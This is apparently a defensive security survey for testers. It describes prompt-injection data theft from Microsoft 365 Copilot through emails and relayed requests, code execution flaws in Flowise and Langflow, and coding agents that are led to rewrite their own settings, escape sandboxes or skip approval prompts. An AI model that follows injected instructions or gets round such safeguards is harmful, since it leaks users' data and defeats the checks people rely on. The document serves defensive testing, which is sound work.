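On December 3, 2026, the team that had found EchoLeak published three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. By then, Cato Networks had bought Aim Security, and the team had become Cato AI Labs. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) describes the attacks as three separate chains for stealing data. All three begin as EchoLeak did, with an email that Copilot retrieves while answering an ordinary question. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft's defenses against prompt injection failed to block any of them.

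In the CVE-2026-124115 attack, Copilot put confidential data into an image's address, the browser loaded the image automatically, and Bing passed the request to the attacker's server. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, compares this with SearchLeak, which needed a click. Cato reported the new attack after Microsoft had fixed SearchLeak, so that fix had not removed every way of using Bing as a relay. It is unclear whether both attacks used the same Bing feature.

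CVE-2026-124132 involved the Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files that Copilot can create and save to OneDrive or SharePoint. The attacker's instructions made Copilot put a link in the new file with confidential data in its address, and Microsoft's servers then requested the link while processing the file in the background. In Cato's tests, these requests arrived between one and eight minutes after the chat had ended. Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026) adds that the user did not have to open the file.

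CVE-2026-78501 involved Copilot's code interpreter. The researchers got code running there to send data directly to an outside server, although Microsoft describes the sandbox in its documentation as having no network access.

Cato AI Labs used AI agents to write test cases, analyze Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt under the researchers' supervision. According to Antipov, agents that customers build with Microsoft's Copilot Studio can use the same code interpreter, but nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected them. Faisal reports that Microsoft has fixed all three flaws on its servers and that Cato knows of no affected customers.

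### The pattern across the series

| Attack | Entry point | Data reached | Exfiltration channel | Safeguard that failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EchoLeak | Email | Chat history and whatever Copilot had retrieved | Image fetched through Teams | Injection classifier, link removal and list of allowed domains |
| Reprompt (Copilot Personal) | Link, one click | Name, location and past conversations | Web page that Copilot fetched | Check on outgoing addresses, which covered only the first request |
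| Copirate 365 | Shared document | Mail and other data open to the user | Font in the HTML preview | Removal of outside images and list of allowed domains |
| SearchLeak | Link, one click | Mail, calendar and indexed files | Image fetched through Bing | Clean-up of the answer, which came too late, and list of allowed domains |
| CoSnitch (Copilot Personal) | Link, one click | Connected mail, files and calendar | Web page that Copilot fetched | Protections against prompts that run automatically |
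| ReLeak | Email | Mail and other data open to the user | Image fetched through Bing, link in a generated file, or code in the interpreter | Injection defenses in all three, and network isolation in the interpreter |

In every row, text from an attacker steered the model. Microsoft added and changed safeguards over these eighteen months, and each repair closed a route that data had taken, but none stopped outside text from influencing the model. Faisal quotes Cato's verdict that "too little progress has been made". Cato sells security products for AI, so it may have an interest in saying this, but researchers with no connection to Cato found the same weakness.

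The channels for getting data out changed more than the entry points did. Displaying images, fetching web pages, previewing HTML, creating files and running code are useful features, but each gave attackers a new way to extract data. The file attack, for example, worked only because the assistant could save a document, which gave Microsoft's background processing a link to follow.

Three of the attacks used Microsoft's own services as relays, Bing twice and Teams once. A list of allowed domains controls only the first request, so it offers little protection if a server on the list will fetch any address it receives and the attacker knows this. Embrace The Red found other weak entries, including a domain under which outside customers could control their own addresses.

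The series does not show that Copilot was getting less safe. Researchers may have found more vulnerabilities because they were looking harder, and AI agents let them look with less effort. EchoLeak, Reprompt and SearchLeak are also less closely connected than The Next Web suggests when it describes each as bypassing the protections that the previous fix was supposed to establish. Reprompt affected a different product from EchoLeak. The order of publication can mislead too, since Varonis reported CoSnitch to Microsoft before the Reprompt patch but published it seven months after the patch.

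### The same leaks in other assistants

The closest match to EchoLeak is ShadowLeak, an attack on the Deep Research feature of OpenAI's ChatGPT, which searches the web and connected accounts to write reports. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an email with visually hidden instructions made the feature search a connected Gmail inbox and visit a web address containing the data it found. The researchers who discovered ShadowLeak reported that it succeeded in all their repeated controlled tests.

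ShadowLeak was harder for a customer to detect than EchoLeak. In EchoLeak, the employee's browser made the first request, so a company that recorded its network traffic might have seen it. In ShadowLeak, Deep Research visited the attacker's address from OpenAI's servers, so monitoring every company laptop would not have recorded the request.

Other companies' assistants also turn links into prompts. Taler credits earlier work on such links in ChatGPT and Perplexity, and Varonis has since described a one-click leak in the assistant from Atlassian, a workplace software company. According to Embrace The Red, Microsoft was the first vendor to fix a leak through images, in 2023, and fixes for Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and others followed.

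These cases show that the pattern comes from how companies build assistants, but they can't be used to rank vendors, because researchers choose which products to attack. Copilot is an attractive target because so many companies give it access to their mail.

Google and OpenAI have published a method that lets an assistant load or visit an address on its own only if their search index already lists it as public. An address the assistant has just made up from someone's private data would normally not be in the index. An attacker may still be able to extract small amounts of data, but the method doesn't depend on recognizing every hostile email. Embrace The Red did not think Copilot had a similar defense in the spring of 2026.

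### What a tester should check

A tester should use accounts they have permission to attack and put a different made-up phrase in each place the assistant can read, such as an email, a calendar entry, a file and an old chat. If one of the phrases turns up on a server the tester controls, the tester knows that data has leaked and where it came from, without having put anyone's real mail at risk.

Testing entry points and exfiltration channels separately at first saves work. The support-desk assistant has three inputs and four channels, which make twelve possible data-theft paths. Seven checks, one for each input and each channel, can show which of those paths are worth testing in full.

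The tester can check the channels without an injection by asking the assistant, as an ordinary user, to show an image from the test server or save a file that links to that server. If a request arrives at the server, the channel is open, even if the classifier blocks every hostile email the tester sends. If nothing arrives, the tester still has to find out why. The browser refusing to load the image is good evidence that the route is closed, at least in that product, but the model declining to write the image is much weaker evidence because it may agree to a differently worded request.

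To find entry points, the tester should check whether the assistant retrieves email from outside the organization and text from shared documents. The list of sources under an answer may omit some of them, since the email used in EchoLeak included an instruction not to cite it. A more reliable test is to put a harmless instruction in the email or document that visibly changes the answer, such as a request to end with a particular word. The tester should also open a link that contains a prompt and see whether the assistant runs the prompt or only fills in the text box.

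The published attacks suggest several more checks that an ordinary test could easily miss:

- **Watch the network while the answer appears.** In SearchLeak, the image request had gone out by the time the finished answer looked safe.
- **Repeat each request and continue the conversation.** Reprompt got past a check that covered only the first request.
- **Leave the test server running after the chat ends.** ReLeak's file requests took up to eight minutes, so a test that stopped with the conversation would have missed them. An hour is a reasonable minimum, and longer is better if the product processes files overnight.
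- **Look for requests from the vendor's machines.** Bing, Teams and Deep Research all contacted outside servers themselves, so the user's browser would not have shown those requests.
- **Use every product that contains the assistant.** A result from Copilot in Word does not settle the question for Excel or Teams.
- **Start a new chat and inspect the memory.** An instruction that failed to leak anything today may have saved itself for later.

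The tester should check whether any service on each domain in the content security policy's list will fetch a URL that a stranger supplies. This takes time, because Copilot's list had dozens of entries when Aim Labs examined it. A customer probably can't examine all of Microsoft's services, but a company that builds its own assistant can keep the list short and know what each entry does.

After a successful test, it also helps to record what the organization's logs show. If the phrase reached the test server and the security team can find no trace of it, the team would probably miss a real theft too. Varonis recommends checking that existing monitoring can detect unusual access to data by Copilot, and disconnecting accounts that nobody needs. Disconnecting accounts limits what an unknown flaw can reach, but it would not necessarily have stopped EchoLeak, which used the mail and files that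 Copilot is meant to read. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented EchoLeak.

A clean test result for a hosted product goes out of date quickly, because Microsoft can add a feature to Copilot without the customer installing anything, as it did with the HTML preview. The tester should keep a list of what the assistant could do on the day of the test and regularly compare it with the current product. If the assistant can now create a new kind of file or open a new kind of page, that feature needs a channel check before anyone relies on the old result.

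## Testing workflow builders that run code, such as Flowise and Langflow

A successful attack on a workflow builder often gives the attacker control of the server and the keys to every service the builder connects to, whereas a successful attack on Copilot exposes what one user can read. Flowise and Langflow are in some respects easier to test than Copilot because they are open source. A tester can install a private copy, read its code and attack it without touching anyone else's data.

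### Why an exposed workflow builder is dangerous

These tools exist to run their users' code. In Flowise, a user can add a JavaScript function to a workflow, have a model write Python to analyze a table, or start an MCP server, a program that offers tools to the model. *JFSA-2025-001380578* (2025), an advisory on one Flowise flaw from the security company JFrog, notes that the feature for starting MCP servers exists to execute operating-system commands. When a stranger runs a command on a workflow builder's server, the feature may therefore be working as the developers intended, and the mistake is that a stranger could reach it.

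Workflow builders also store passwords and keys. A chatbot that answers questions from a company's database, for example, needs the database password and a key for the model. In April 2026, Flowise disclosed that two of its web addresses returned such secrets to anyone who requested the settings of a public chatflow (Flowise's term for the workflow behind a chatbot). According to GitLab's *GHSA-w47f-j8rh-wx87* (2026), the responses included API keys and passwords in plain text, and the container image of version 3.0.13 lacked the function that should have removed them.

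Another flaw gave strangers access tokens for the outside services connected to a public chatflow. They needed the chatflow's identifier, but GCVE's *GHSA-6f7g-v4pp-r667* (2026) reproduces a Flowise advisory warning that treating the identifier as a secret would not help. Public chatflows are open to the internet without a login by design. Attackers can also run up charges on a key without seeing it. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Flowise package* lists a flaw that let strangers generate unlimited speech audio at a chatflow owner's expense.

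Many of these servers probably host prototypes that someone built on a laptop, where a login is a nuisance, and later moved so that colleagues or customers could use them. The tools' early defaults suited laptop use. Before version 3.0.1, Flowise had no login unless the operator configured one. Until October 2026, Langflow's default setting logged in every visitor as a superuser, an administrator with full control. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) quotes a warning in Langflow's code that this setting "should only be used in development environments."

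### How text becomes code in Flowise

Suppose the appliance company from the support-desk example also uses Flowise to run a website chatbot that answers questions about a table of spare parts. Customers can send it messages, several employees have API keys, and a few people can edit the workflow. At different times, four flaws in Flowise would have let someone in one of these groups run code on the server.

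The first flaw, CVE-2025-59528, is in how Flowise handled the settings that a user enters as text to connect it to an MCP server. Flowise passed this text to a JavaScript function that runs whatever it receives as code. The code ran with Flowise's full privileges, so it could read files and run commands. OSV's *CVE-2025-59528* (2025) gives the flaw the maximum score of 10.0, and Flowise fixed it in version 3.0.6. The feature did not need this function, because programs that read such settings without running them are common.

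Custom functions are harder to secure because Flowise has to run the JavaScript that users write. Flowise protected them with a login and a sandbox, but CVE-2026-46442 allowed code to escape the sandbox. Flowise's advisory, reproduced in CIRCL's *GHSA-9RVC-VF7M-PGM2* (2026), explains that the web address for running a custom function accepted any valid login or API key without checking the holder's permissions. Other sensitive addresses in Flowise did check them. At the appliance company, any employee with an API key could have submitted code.

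Flowise then ran the code in one of two sandboxes. If the operator had set up a key for E2B, an outside service for running untrusted code, Flowise used E2B. Otherwise it switched without warning to NodeVM, which runs inside the Flowise program and tries to keep the code from reaching the rest of it. An error object from outside NodeVM could leak into the sandbox, and the attacker's code could use it to escape. Flowise's setup files did not require an E2B key, so the advisory concludes that most self-hosted servers were vulnerable.

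Version 3.1.2 fixed the flaw. The advisory had recommended adding the missing permission check and refusing to run the code if E2B was unavailable. A sound sandbox would protect the company from an attacker who stole an editor's password, but the permission check would not. A 2025 entry in GitLab's list describes an earlier escape from NodeVM through packages that control a web browser. That escape still affects later versions if the operator turns on ALLOW_BUILTIN_DEP.

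The other two flaws are in the CSV Agent, which the company's chatbot would use to read its parts table. Flowise built a short Python program with the encoded text of the table inside quotation marks. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-69264* (2026), Flowise did not check that text, so a crafted value could end the quotation early and add commands. This is essentially the same mistake as SQL injection, and the same fix resolves it completely: pass the value separately from the code.

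Flowise ran the Python in Pyodide, a version of Python that works inside a JavaScript program. Pyodide lets Python code use JavaScript, and Flowise had not blocked this, so the added commands could reach the server's files and operating system. An attacker needed permission to edit workflows to plant the crafted value. After that, any message to the public chatbot would trigger it, so an investigator who traced the triggering request might find an innocent customer.

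An outsider can exploit CVE-2026-70477 without inside help. It is a prompt injection of the kind already described for the CSV Agent, so a customer's message can be enough to get hostile Python past Flowise's blocklist and into Pyodide. GitLab's *CVE-2026-70477* (2026) scores the flaw 9.0 and rates the attack's complexity as high, possibly because the attack depends on how the model responds.

Attacker input comes through a file in one of the two CSV Agent flaws and through a model in the other, but it reaches the same Python environment in both. Isolating that environment from the server would have contained both flaws, and the two advisories link to the same code change in version 3.1.3. Testers therefore have reason to start where code runs and work backward to everything that can send text there.

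### Whether CVE-2025-59528 needs an API token

Published reports differ on who could exploit the configuration flaw. SonicWall's *FlowiseAI Custom MCP Node Remote Code Execution (CVE-2025-59528)* describes the attackers as unauthenticated, and the 10.0 score is also based on attackers needing no account. Flowise's advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-3GCM-F6QX-FF7P* (2025), gives the same score but states that "only an API token is required", and its demonstration includes one.

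In version 3.0.5, the only version that Flowise lists as affected, an attacker needs a token. The text and the demonstration agree on this, and they are stronger evidence than the score. The later advisory on custom functions also confirms that a general login check covers addresses of this type.

SonicWall traces the flaw back to version 2.2.7-patch.1, and Flowise had no login by default before 3.0.1. If SonicWall is right about the affected versions, an attacker could have exploited the flaw without a token on servers that ran versions before 3.0.1 with default settings. SonicWall's description would then be correct for those servers, and Flowise's would be correct for 3.0.5.

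Requiring a login barely lowers the score. CVE-2026-46442 has the same CVSS 3.1 metrics except that the attacker needs a low-privilege account, and it scores 9.9. The requirement matters more to operators, who can find out who holds API keys but can't identify everyone on the internet. But a login requirement gives little protection if attackers can easily get into an account. In 2025, Flowise disclosed a flaw that gave anyone who asked a working password-reset token for any user.

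### Commands that Flowise runs on purpose

JFrog found that strangers could use Flowise's MCP feature to run commands on servers that had no login (CVE-2025-8943). Even with a login, Flowise had no roles to limit which users could run commands. GitLab's *CVE-2025-8943* (2025) lists every version up to 3.0.5 as affected and gives no solution, which is understandable because the feature is meant to run commands.

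Flowise later blocked the options that make npx, a tool that downloads and runs JavaScript packages, install a package without asking. GitLab's *CVE-2026-69263* (2026) reports that this filter worked, but npx also reads settings from environment variables, which are named values passed to a program when it starts. Flowise blocked only four of these by name, so an attacker could turn on automatic installation through a different variable. *CVE-2026-69263* (2026) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists 3.1.3 as the version that fixed the bypass.

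The attack on CVE-2026-41268 also used an environment variable. Flowise's API Override feature lets each request change some of a chatflow's settings, for example to keep customers' conversations separate. Flowise checked which settings a request could change but made an exception for uploaded files. The exception was too loose, so an attacker could use it to change how an MCP server started.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-41268* (2026) describes this as an attack that needs one request, no login and no knowledge of the server. The fuller copy of the advisory in Corgea's *Flowise* adds that the attack works only if the chatflow is public, contains an MCP tool and has API Override turned on. API Override is off by default. The spare-parts chatbot would probably have been safe from this flaw, since it doesn't need an MCP tool.

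| Flaw | Cause | Access needed | Fixed version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-2025-8943 | Feature for running commands has too little access control | None by default before 3.0.1, otherwise a login | None listed in 2025; 3.1.3 fixes a bypass of the later restrictions |
| CVE-2025-59528 | Flowise evaluates configuration text as JavaScript | API token on 3.0.5; possibly none on older servers without a login | 3.0.6 |
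| CVE-2026-41268 | Request can change settings that the operator never opened | None, if the chatflow is public, allows overrides and has an MCP tool | Before 3.1.3, which already blocked the variable |
| CVE-2026-46442 | Missing permission check and escapable sandbox | Any login or API key | 3.1.2 |
| CVE-2026-69264 | Flowise pastes file text into Python source | Permission to edit a workflow, then none to trigger the attack | 3.1.3 |
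| CVE-2026-70477 | Model writes Python that a blocklist fails to stop | None, if the attacker can message a chatflow with a CSV Agent | 3.1.3 |

Blocklists failed repeatedly in these cases. An earlier prompt injection flaw in the same CSV Agent function, described in GitLab's *CVE-2026-41264* (2026), became public on April 21, 2026. Two days later, Flowise received the report that became CVE-2026-70477, according to Zero Day Initiative's *Flowise CSV Agent Prompt Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026). Other researchers bypassed the list of forbidden Python with look-alike letters from other alphabets, and with a data-loading function missing from the list.

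Langflow had a similar flaw. It lets operators publish workflows that anyone can run, and it uses a list of forbidden components to reject workflows that could execute code. IBM (2026) disclosed in July that the list omitted several components that execute code, including Langflow's own CSV agent, so an attacker without an account could run code on the server. IBM rated the severity of this flaw (CVE-2026-13448) at 8.1 and fixed it in version 1.10.2.

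A blocklist in front of an interpreter is hard to make complete, because a programming language can do many dangerous things and a new library or component can add more. A tester who finds one should therefore work out what code could reach if it got past the list. If it could reach the whole server, that is worth reporting even before anyone has found a gap in the list.

### How Langflow checked code by running it

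Langflow users can write their own components in Python, and Langflow checks the code for them. CVE-2025-3248 is a flaw in how that check worked. According to Keysight's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025), Langflow parsed the submitted code into a tree that represents its structure, compiled the tree into a form Python can run, and executed the result. Parsing and compiling can find a syntax error without running the submitted code, but the last step ran it on the server.

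*Unsafe at Any Speed* (Sunkavally, 2025), the discoverer's own report, called the flaw easy to exploit. From version 1.3.0, the check was supposed to require a login, but Langflow still executed the code. Intruder's *CVE-2026-8481* (2026) describes a flaw, scored 9.9, at the same web address more than a year later. In versions up to 1.10.0, any logged-in user could still run operating-system commands through that address.

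The login requirement gave little protection on a server with default settings, because another Langflow web address issued login tokens when automatic login was on. IBM wrote in its bulletin on CVE-2026-9103 that anyone who could reach the server could get a superuser token without a password, and that the token was valid for 365 days. An attacker could then use the token to submit code to the address that accepted it. IBM assigned this combination a separate identifier, CVE-2026-9198, scored it 9.8, and fixed it in version 1.10.1 in July 2026. CISA added it to the KEV catalog the following month.

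Running Langflow on a private network did not fully protect it, because its defaults also let any website send requests to it from a visitor's browser and read the replies. IBM warned that a malicious site could steal a token this way. If an employee could open Langflow on the office network, a malicious page open in the same browser might have been able to reach it too.

### Automatic login as superuser

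The setting behind these tokens is LANGFLOW_AUTO_LOGIN, and its effect depends on the version. Before version 1.5, it let anyone use the visual editor and the API without signing in. From 1.5, Langflow required a key for most API requests even with automatic login on, but the editor still signed visitors in automatically and, according to the documentation, the MCP addresses did not require a key. An operator who tested the API and received an error could have wrongly concluded that the server was closed to anonymous users.

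Langflow's automatic login created a superuser account with a fixed name and password, and turning the setting off did not always delete it. Horizon3's *Hardcoded Langflow Default Superuser Vulnerability* explains that the clean-up meant to delete the account skipped any account with a recorded login, and automatic login itself recorded one during normal use. In versions up to 1.10.1, an operator who had followed the advice to turn the setting off could therefore still have a server that accepted the default password. IBM (2026) published a bulletin in July on fixed credentials in the same versions, apparently for the same account, and listed 1.10.2 as the fixed version.

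Langflow 1.13.0, released on October 22, 2026, turned automatic login off by default. Version 1.12.8, a smaller upgrade released the same day, left it on and still had the four flaws that IBM disclosed the following week.

IBM attributed one of those four to "an incomplete remediation of an auto-login security control." The Hacker News notes that IBM's bulletin does not make clear whether a server with automatic login turned off is vulnerable. Until IBM clarifies this, turning off automatic login is not a substitute for upgrading to 1.13.0.

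IBM's August bulletin, *Langflow is affected by multiple authentication bypass, path traversal, authorization*, describes an earlier fix to Langflow's access controls that was also incomplete. The fix was in the code that decides whether an MCP request needs a key. That code left the default authentication mode, "none", off the list of modes that required a key. When the optional MCP Composer component was enabled, Langflow treated unauthenticated callers as the superuser.

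Each of these fixes covered a particular endpoint or account, but other parts of the program still assumed that a visitor could be the superuser. A tester checking such a fix should look for the same assumption everywhere else in the program. In Langflow, the editor, the ordinary API and the MCP endpoints should each be tested separately.

### Checks on a running instance

The version number is the first thing to check. Any Flowise server below 3.1.3 or Langflow server below 1.13.0 has at least one of the flaws described here, so the operator can act without trying an exploit. A failed exploit would be weak evidence that the server is safe, because the tester may have made a mistake. These versions are minimums, since both projects keep publishing new flaws. On October 29, IBM released records for 29 more in Langflow.

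The next checks test whether someone can use the server without logging in. From a computer outside the company, the operator should open the server's address in a private browser window, which has no saved login. If the editor appears, anyone who finds the address can probably use it too. If nothing loads, the operator should repeat the test from the office network, since a visitor or an infected laptop might be connected to it. The operator should also test the API and MCP addresses separately, without a key.

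Metasploit, a widely used security-testing toolkit, already has a test module for Langflow's October authentication flaw. The module connects to the server's MCP address without credentials and lists the available tools, but doesn't run any code. Operators can use it on their own servers. If it returns a list of tools, the server is exposed, but an empty result is less conclusive. The module's author lists versions 1.5.0 to 1.11.4 as affected, while IBM lists 1.0.0 to 1.12.8.

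Explicitly turning off Langflow's automatic login is safer than relying on the new default, because an old configuration file may still turn it on. The operator should first prepare the existing account for password sign-in. Anyone who gets locked out should follow Langflow's recovery steps rather than delete or reinstall the program, which can permanently remove workflows, according to its documentation. Once the setting is off, the operator should check whether the old default username and password still work and look for superuser accounts nobody recognizes.

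A server with a working login can still give ordinary users too much power. To check, the operator can create an account or API key with as few permissions as possible, then use it to try to run a custom function, read stored credentials and open another team's files. This test would have revealed the custom-function flaw. GitLab's list contains many similar mistakes in Flowise. In several, the server copied every field of a request into its database, including the one that records which workspace an item belongs to, so a user could move an item into another team's workspace. In another, a logged-in user could get past permission checks by labeling a request as internal.

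To check whether public chatflows expose API keys, the operator can put a made-up key in a test chatflow, make it public and request its settings while logged out. If the made-up key appears in the response, real keys would too. The operator can also list every public chatflow that contains a CSV Agent, an Airtable Agent or an MCP tool, and turn off API Override wherever nobody uses it. At the appliance company, a search form could answer most questions about spare parts without a model writing any Python.

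To assess the sandbox in Flowise, the operator should check whether an E2B key is present and whether ALLOW_BUILTIN_DEP is on. These settings are more informative than testing whether a custom function can read a file on the server. A failed read does not prove that the sandbox works, because NodeVM blocks ordinary attempts and the published escape used an unusual one. The E2B key covers only the code that Flowise sends to E2B, so the Python in the CSV Agent needs a separate check.

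The operator should also find out what an attacker could reach after running code. From a command line inside the container, the operator can check which user Flowise runs as, which keys are in its environment and which other machines it can contact. In the API Override attack, commands ran as root, the most powerful user in the container. Even if the container protects the machine it runs on, an attacker inside it could read a database password stored there and use it to get into the database.

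Operators should use a firewall outside the application to limit which network addresses it can reach. Flowise's component for making web requests originally did not restrict requests to internal addresses by default, including the address from which programs on a cloud server can fetch the server's credentials. Flowise then added a shared safety check, but several of its tools sent requests without using it. The operator can test the firewall by having a workflow request a page from a harmless internal server. If the page comes back, an attacker could use Flowise to explore the internal network without running any code.

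If any of the logged-out checks gave access to the editor or revealed a key, the operator should assume that someone else has already found it. Upgrading closes the flaw but leaves copied keys working, so the operator also has to replace the keys for models, databases and connected services. Langflow operators need to replace the signing key too, as CrowdSec advised for the path traversal flaw. Otherwise, a superuser token that an attacker collected before the upgrade could remain valid for up to a year.

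## Testing coding assistants and agents that run on a user's machine

Coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code read a software project, edit its files and run commands in the developer's terminal. They usually run under the developer's own account, so a hostile command can do anything the developer can. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) point out in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* that source code, login keys, cloud tokens and the right to publish software packages often sit close together on a developer's computer. An attacker who gains that publishing right can also attack everyone who installs the packages.

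Much of the text these assistants read comes from strangers, including the setup instructions in a repository (a project's stored files and their history), bug reports that anyone can file, error logs and web pages. An attacker who hides instructions in one of these may be able to run a command on the developer's machine. That command can often contact the attacker's server directly, so there is less need to find an unguarded image or link.

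Most assistants ask the developer before doing anything risky, run commands in a sandbox, or do both. Most published flaws are ways to bypass these safeguards, and several work without misleading the model.

### Settings files the agent can write

An assistant's settings determine which actions need the developer's approval. Teams often keep some of these settings in the project's files so that everyone works the same way. An assistant that can edit those files may therefore be able to edit its own settings.

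Embrace the Red's *GitHub Copilot* describes the best-known case, CVE-2025-53773. Copilot in the code editor VS Code could change project files without asking, and saved the changes immediately. An attacker could exploit this by hiding instructions in a source file, web page or bug report to make Copilot run commands without the developer's approval. The attack sometimes worked with invisible text too, though models often refused to follow it.

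Johann Rehberger, who runs Embrace the Red, reported the flaw on June 29, 2025. Microsoft told him a few weeks later that it was already tracking the problem, and fixed it in August. At least two other researchers had found it independently. MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025) includes a note CISA added the day after the fix, saying it knew of no exploitation. In November, Ari Marzouk, one of the other researchers who had found the flaw, announced that he had bypassed the fix and that Microsoft had released a second one under CVE-2025-64660. Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773* reproduces his post.

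Rehberger had warned Microsoft that other project files were also dangerous, including those that define automatic tasks or list MCP servers. If a developer uses two assistants, one may also be able to edit the other's settings. Confirming that an assistant can no longer change the setting named in an advisory therefore checks only part of the problem.

The mistake was still occurring a year later. Adversa AI's *Top AI Coding Agent security resources* (2026) summarizes a July case in which Kiro, Amazon's coding editor, could rewrite its own MCP settings after reading hidden text on a web page. In Kiro's default mode, no approval prompt effectively prevented this.

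An agent can also use such files to get around a sandbox. Cohen and colleagues escaped the restrictions of Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent wrote a file that it was allowed to write, and a program outside the sandbox later ran the file or trusted its contents. In one Cursor case, that program was an ordinary editor extension. Many tools on a developer's computer take instructions from project files, so the rest of the computer may be at risk even if the agent can only write inside the project.

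### Project files trusted on opening

An attacker can supply the dangerous file with the project instead of relying on the agent to write it. In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) describe three such flaws that they and their colleagues at the security company Check Point found in Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line assistant. Anyone who can add files to a project can also change the Claude Code settings stored in it.

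These settings can include hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at certain moments, for example to tidy the code after each edit. When a developer opened an unfamiliar project, Claude Code asked whether to trust it, and the wording suggested that it would ask again before executing anything. It then ran the project's hooks without asking again. The second flaw, CVE-2025-59536, let a project start its own MCP servers before the developer answered the trust prompt.

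The third flaw, CVE-2026-21852, let a project redirect Claude Code's traffic, including the developer's API key, to an attacker, again before the developer had answered. The attacker could use the key to run up charges and to read and delete files that colleagues had stored in the same shared workspace.

Anthropic fixed the three flaws 36, 19 and 61 days after Check Point reported them. It made the warning about hooks clearer, and made Claude Code wait for the developer's answer before starting MCP servers or sending requests. Check Point published its account in February 2026, after the last fix.

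In September 2026, Manifold Security published eight similar flaws affecting seven command-line agents. A project's settings for Git, the program that tracks changes to code, could make the agent run an attacker's command without approval. According to *The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it* (Heaton, 2026), the command ran in Claude Code before the developer had accepted the trust prompt, and in Qwen Code before the developer had logged in. OpenAI published three CVEs for the same kind of flaw in Codex.

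In *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit*, paddo (2026) points out that VS Code had closed this hole in 2021. The company Sonar found it in Claude Code in April 2026 and Anthropic fixed it, but it came back in June, and a second route was still open on September 1. Five of Manifold's eight reports duplicated earlier ones. If several researchers found the same flaws separately, an attacker could probably have found them too.

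Criminals have already used the general method. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) cites a campaign, described by Microsoft, in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to download and trust malicious projects, and VS Code then ran tasks from them. In another case, three malicious packages installed hooks that ran whenever a developer reopened an affected project in Claude Code. This is stronger evidence of danger than there is for the attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot.

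Datadog Security Labs also tested how much a better review prompt helps. Codex makes developers review each hook before it first runs. But once a developer had trusted a project, Codex started the MCP servers defined in it without that review, so someone who inspected only the hooks would have missed the servers.

### Commands approved by pattern matching

Coding assistants run some commands without asking, typically those that only read files, because a developer who had to approve every command would soon stop reading the prompts. The assistant decides whether to ask based on the command's text, but the shell that runs the command interprets that text by its own complicated rules. If the two interpretations differ, the assistant can mistake a dangerous command for a harmless one and run it without approval.

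GitLab's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025) reports that Claude Code before version 1.0.93 made errors in parsing shell commands, which let an attacker get past its read-only check and run code. The attacker first had to get text into the model's input, which is rarely difficult when the assistant reads other people's code. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025) lists severity scores of 8.7 under CVSS 4.0 and 9.8 under version 3.

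Cohen and colleagues found a related mistake in Codex, which treated a Git command as safe because of its name, even though some uses of it are unsafe. OpenAI fixed this in version 0.95.0 and paid a bounty for a high-severity flaw. Security engineers usually prefer a list of allowed commands to a list of forbidden ones, the kind that failed in Flowise. That preference is sound, but allowing a command by name is safe only if every way of using it is safe.

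Even a perfect check of each command would miss attacks that combine individually harmless commands. Adversa AI's digest describes one such research attack, MOSAIC, which succeeded 96.59% of the time against real coding agents doing ordinary development work.

A sandbox enforced by the operating system is a better safeguard because it limits what a command can do however the command is written, but it still needs testing. In July 2026, researchers disclosed two flaws in Cursor, both rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, that let a prompt injection escape the sandbox for terminal commands and run code on the developer's machine. Antigravity's macOS sandbox had a more basic weakness, according to Cohen and colleagues, because it allowed any action that was not explicitly forbidden.

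### Local services with weak authentication

Many agents run a local service, a program that waits for requests from other programs on the same computer. A malicious web page may be able to reach this service through the user's browser, as with Langflow on a private network. Developers may still think the service needs little protection, since an outsider can't connect to it directly.

CVE-2026-25253 affected OpenClaw, an open source agent that takes requests through messaging apps. OpenClaw's service required a secret token, but depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) explains that a crafted link could make OpenClaw's control page send the token to an attacker, and that the service accepted connections from any website. One visit to a malicious page was therefore enough to let the attacker run commands on the user's computer without the user's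 approval.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) confirms that the attack worked even when OpenClaw accepted connections only from the user's own machine. All versions up to 2026.1.24-1 were vulnerable. The fix makes OpenClaw ask before it connects to a new address. Users whose token may have leaked should also replace it.

Anyone with the token could turn off OpenClaw's approval prompts and its sandbox, because OpenClaw managed both through the same service. A tester who finds a local service should check whether it requires a credential and what a valid credential can change.

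Agents can also misuse other software's services. Docker, which many developers use to run programs in containers, has a local service with broad access to the computer. Cohen and colleagues found that Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI could reach this service from inside their restrictions and use it to do things they were not allowed to do themselves. Vaughan (2026) reports that Cursor fixed the problem, Google called it documented behavior, and OpenAI paid a bounty but classified the finding as informational because Codex needs explicit network permission to reach Docker. OpenAI's answer is reasonable for a developer who has never granted that permission, so testers should record which permissions were on.

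Browsers built into coding assistants are a newer concern. In *AI Coding Assistants’ Built-In Browsers Open a Path to Developer Secrets*, Smith (2026) reported in November that malicious pages could exploit the browsers in Cursor, Copilot, Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop to steal credentials and reach local files. The pages could also get agents to disable their own safeguards.

### IDEsaster and the Month of AI Bugs

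Two large collections of findings show how common these mistakes were in 2025. Marzouk published the first, IDEsaster, in December after six months of work on code editors with built-in AI. The Hacker News (2025) counted more than 30 vulnerabilities, 24 with CVE identifiers, in products including Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, GitHub Copilot, Zed, Roo Code, Junie and Cline. The attacks combined prompt injection with legitimate editor features, and Marzouk was most surprised that several of them worked in every product he tested.

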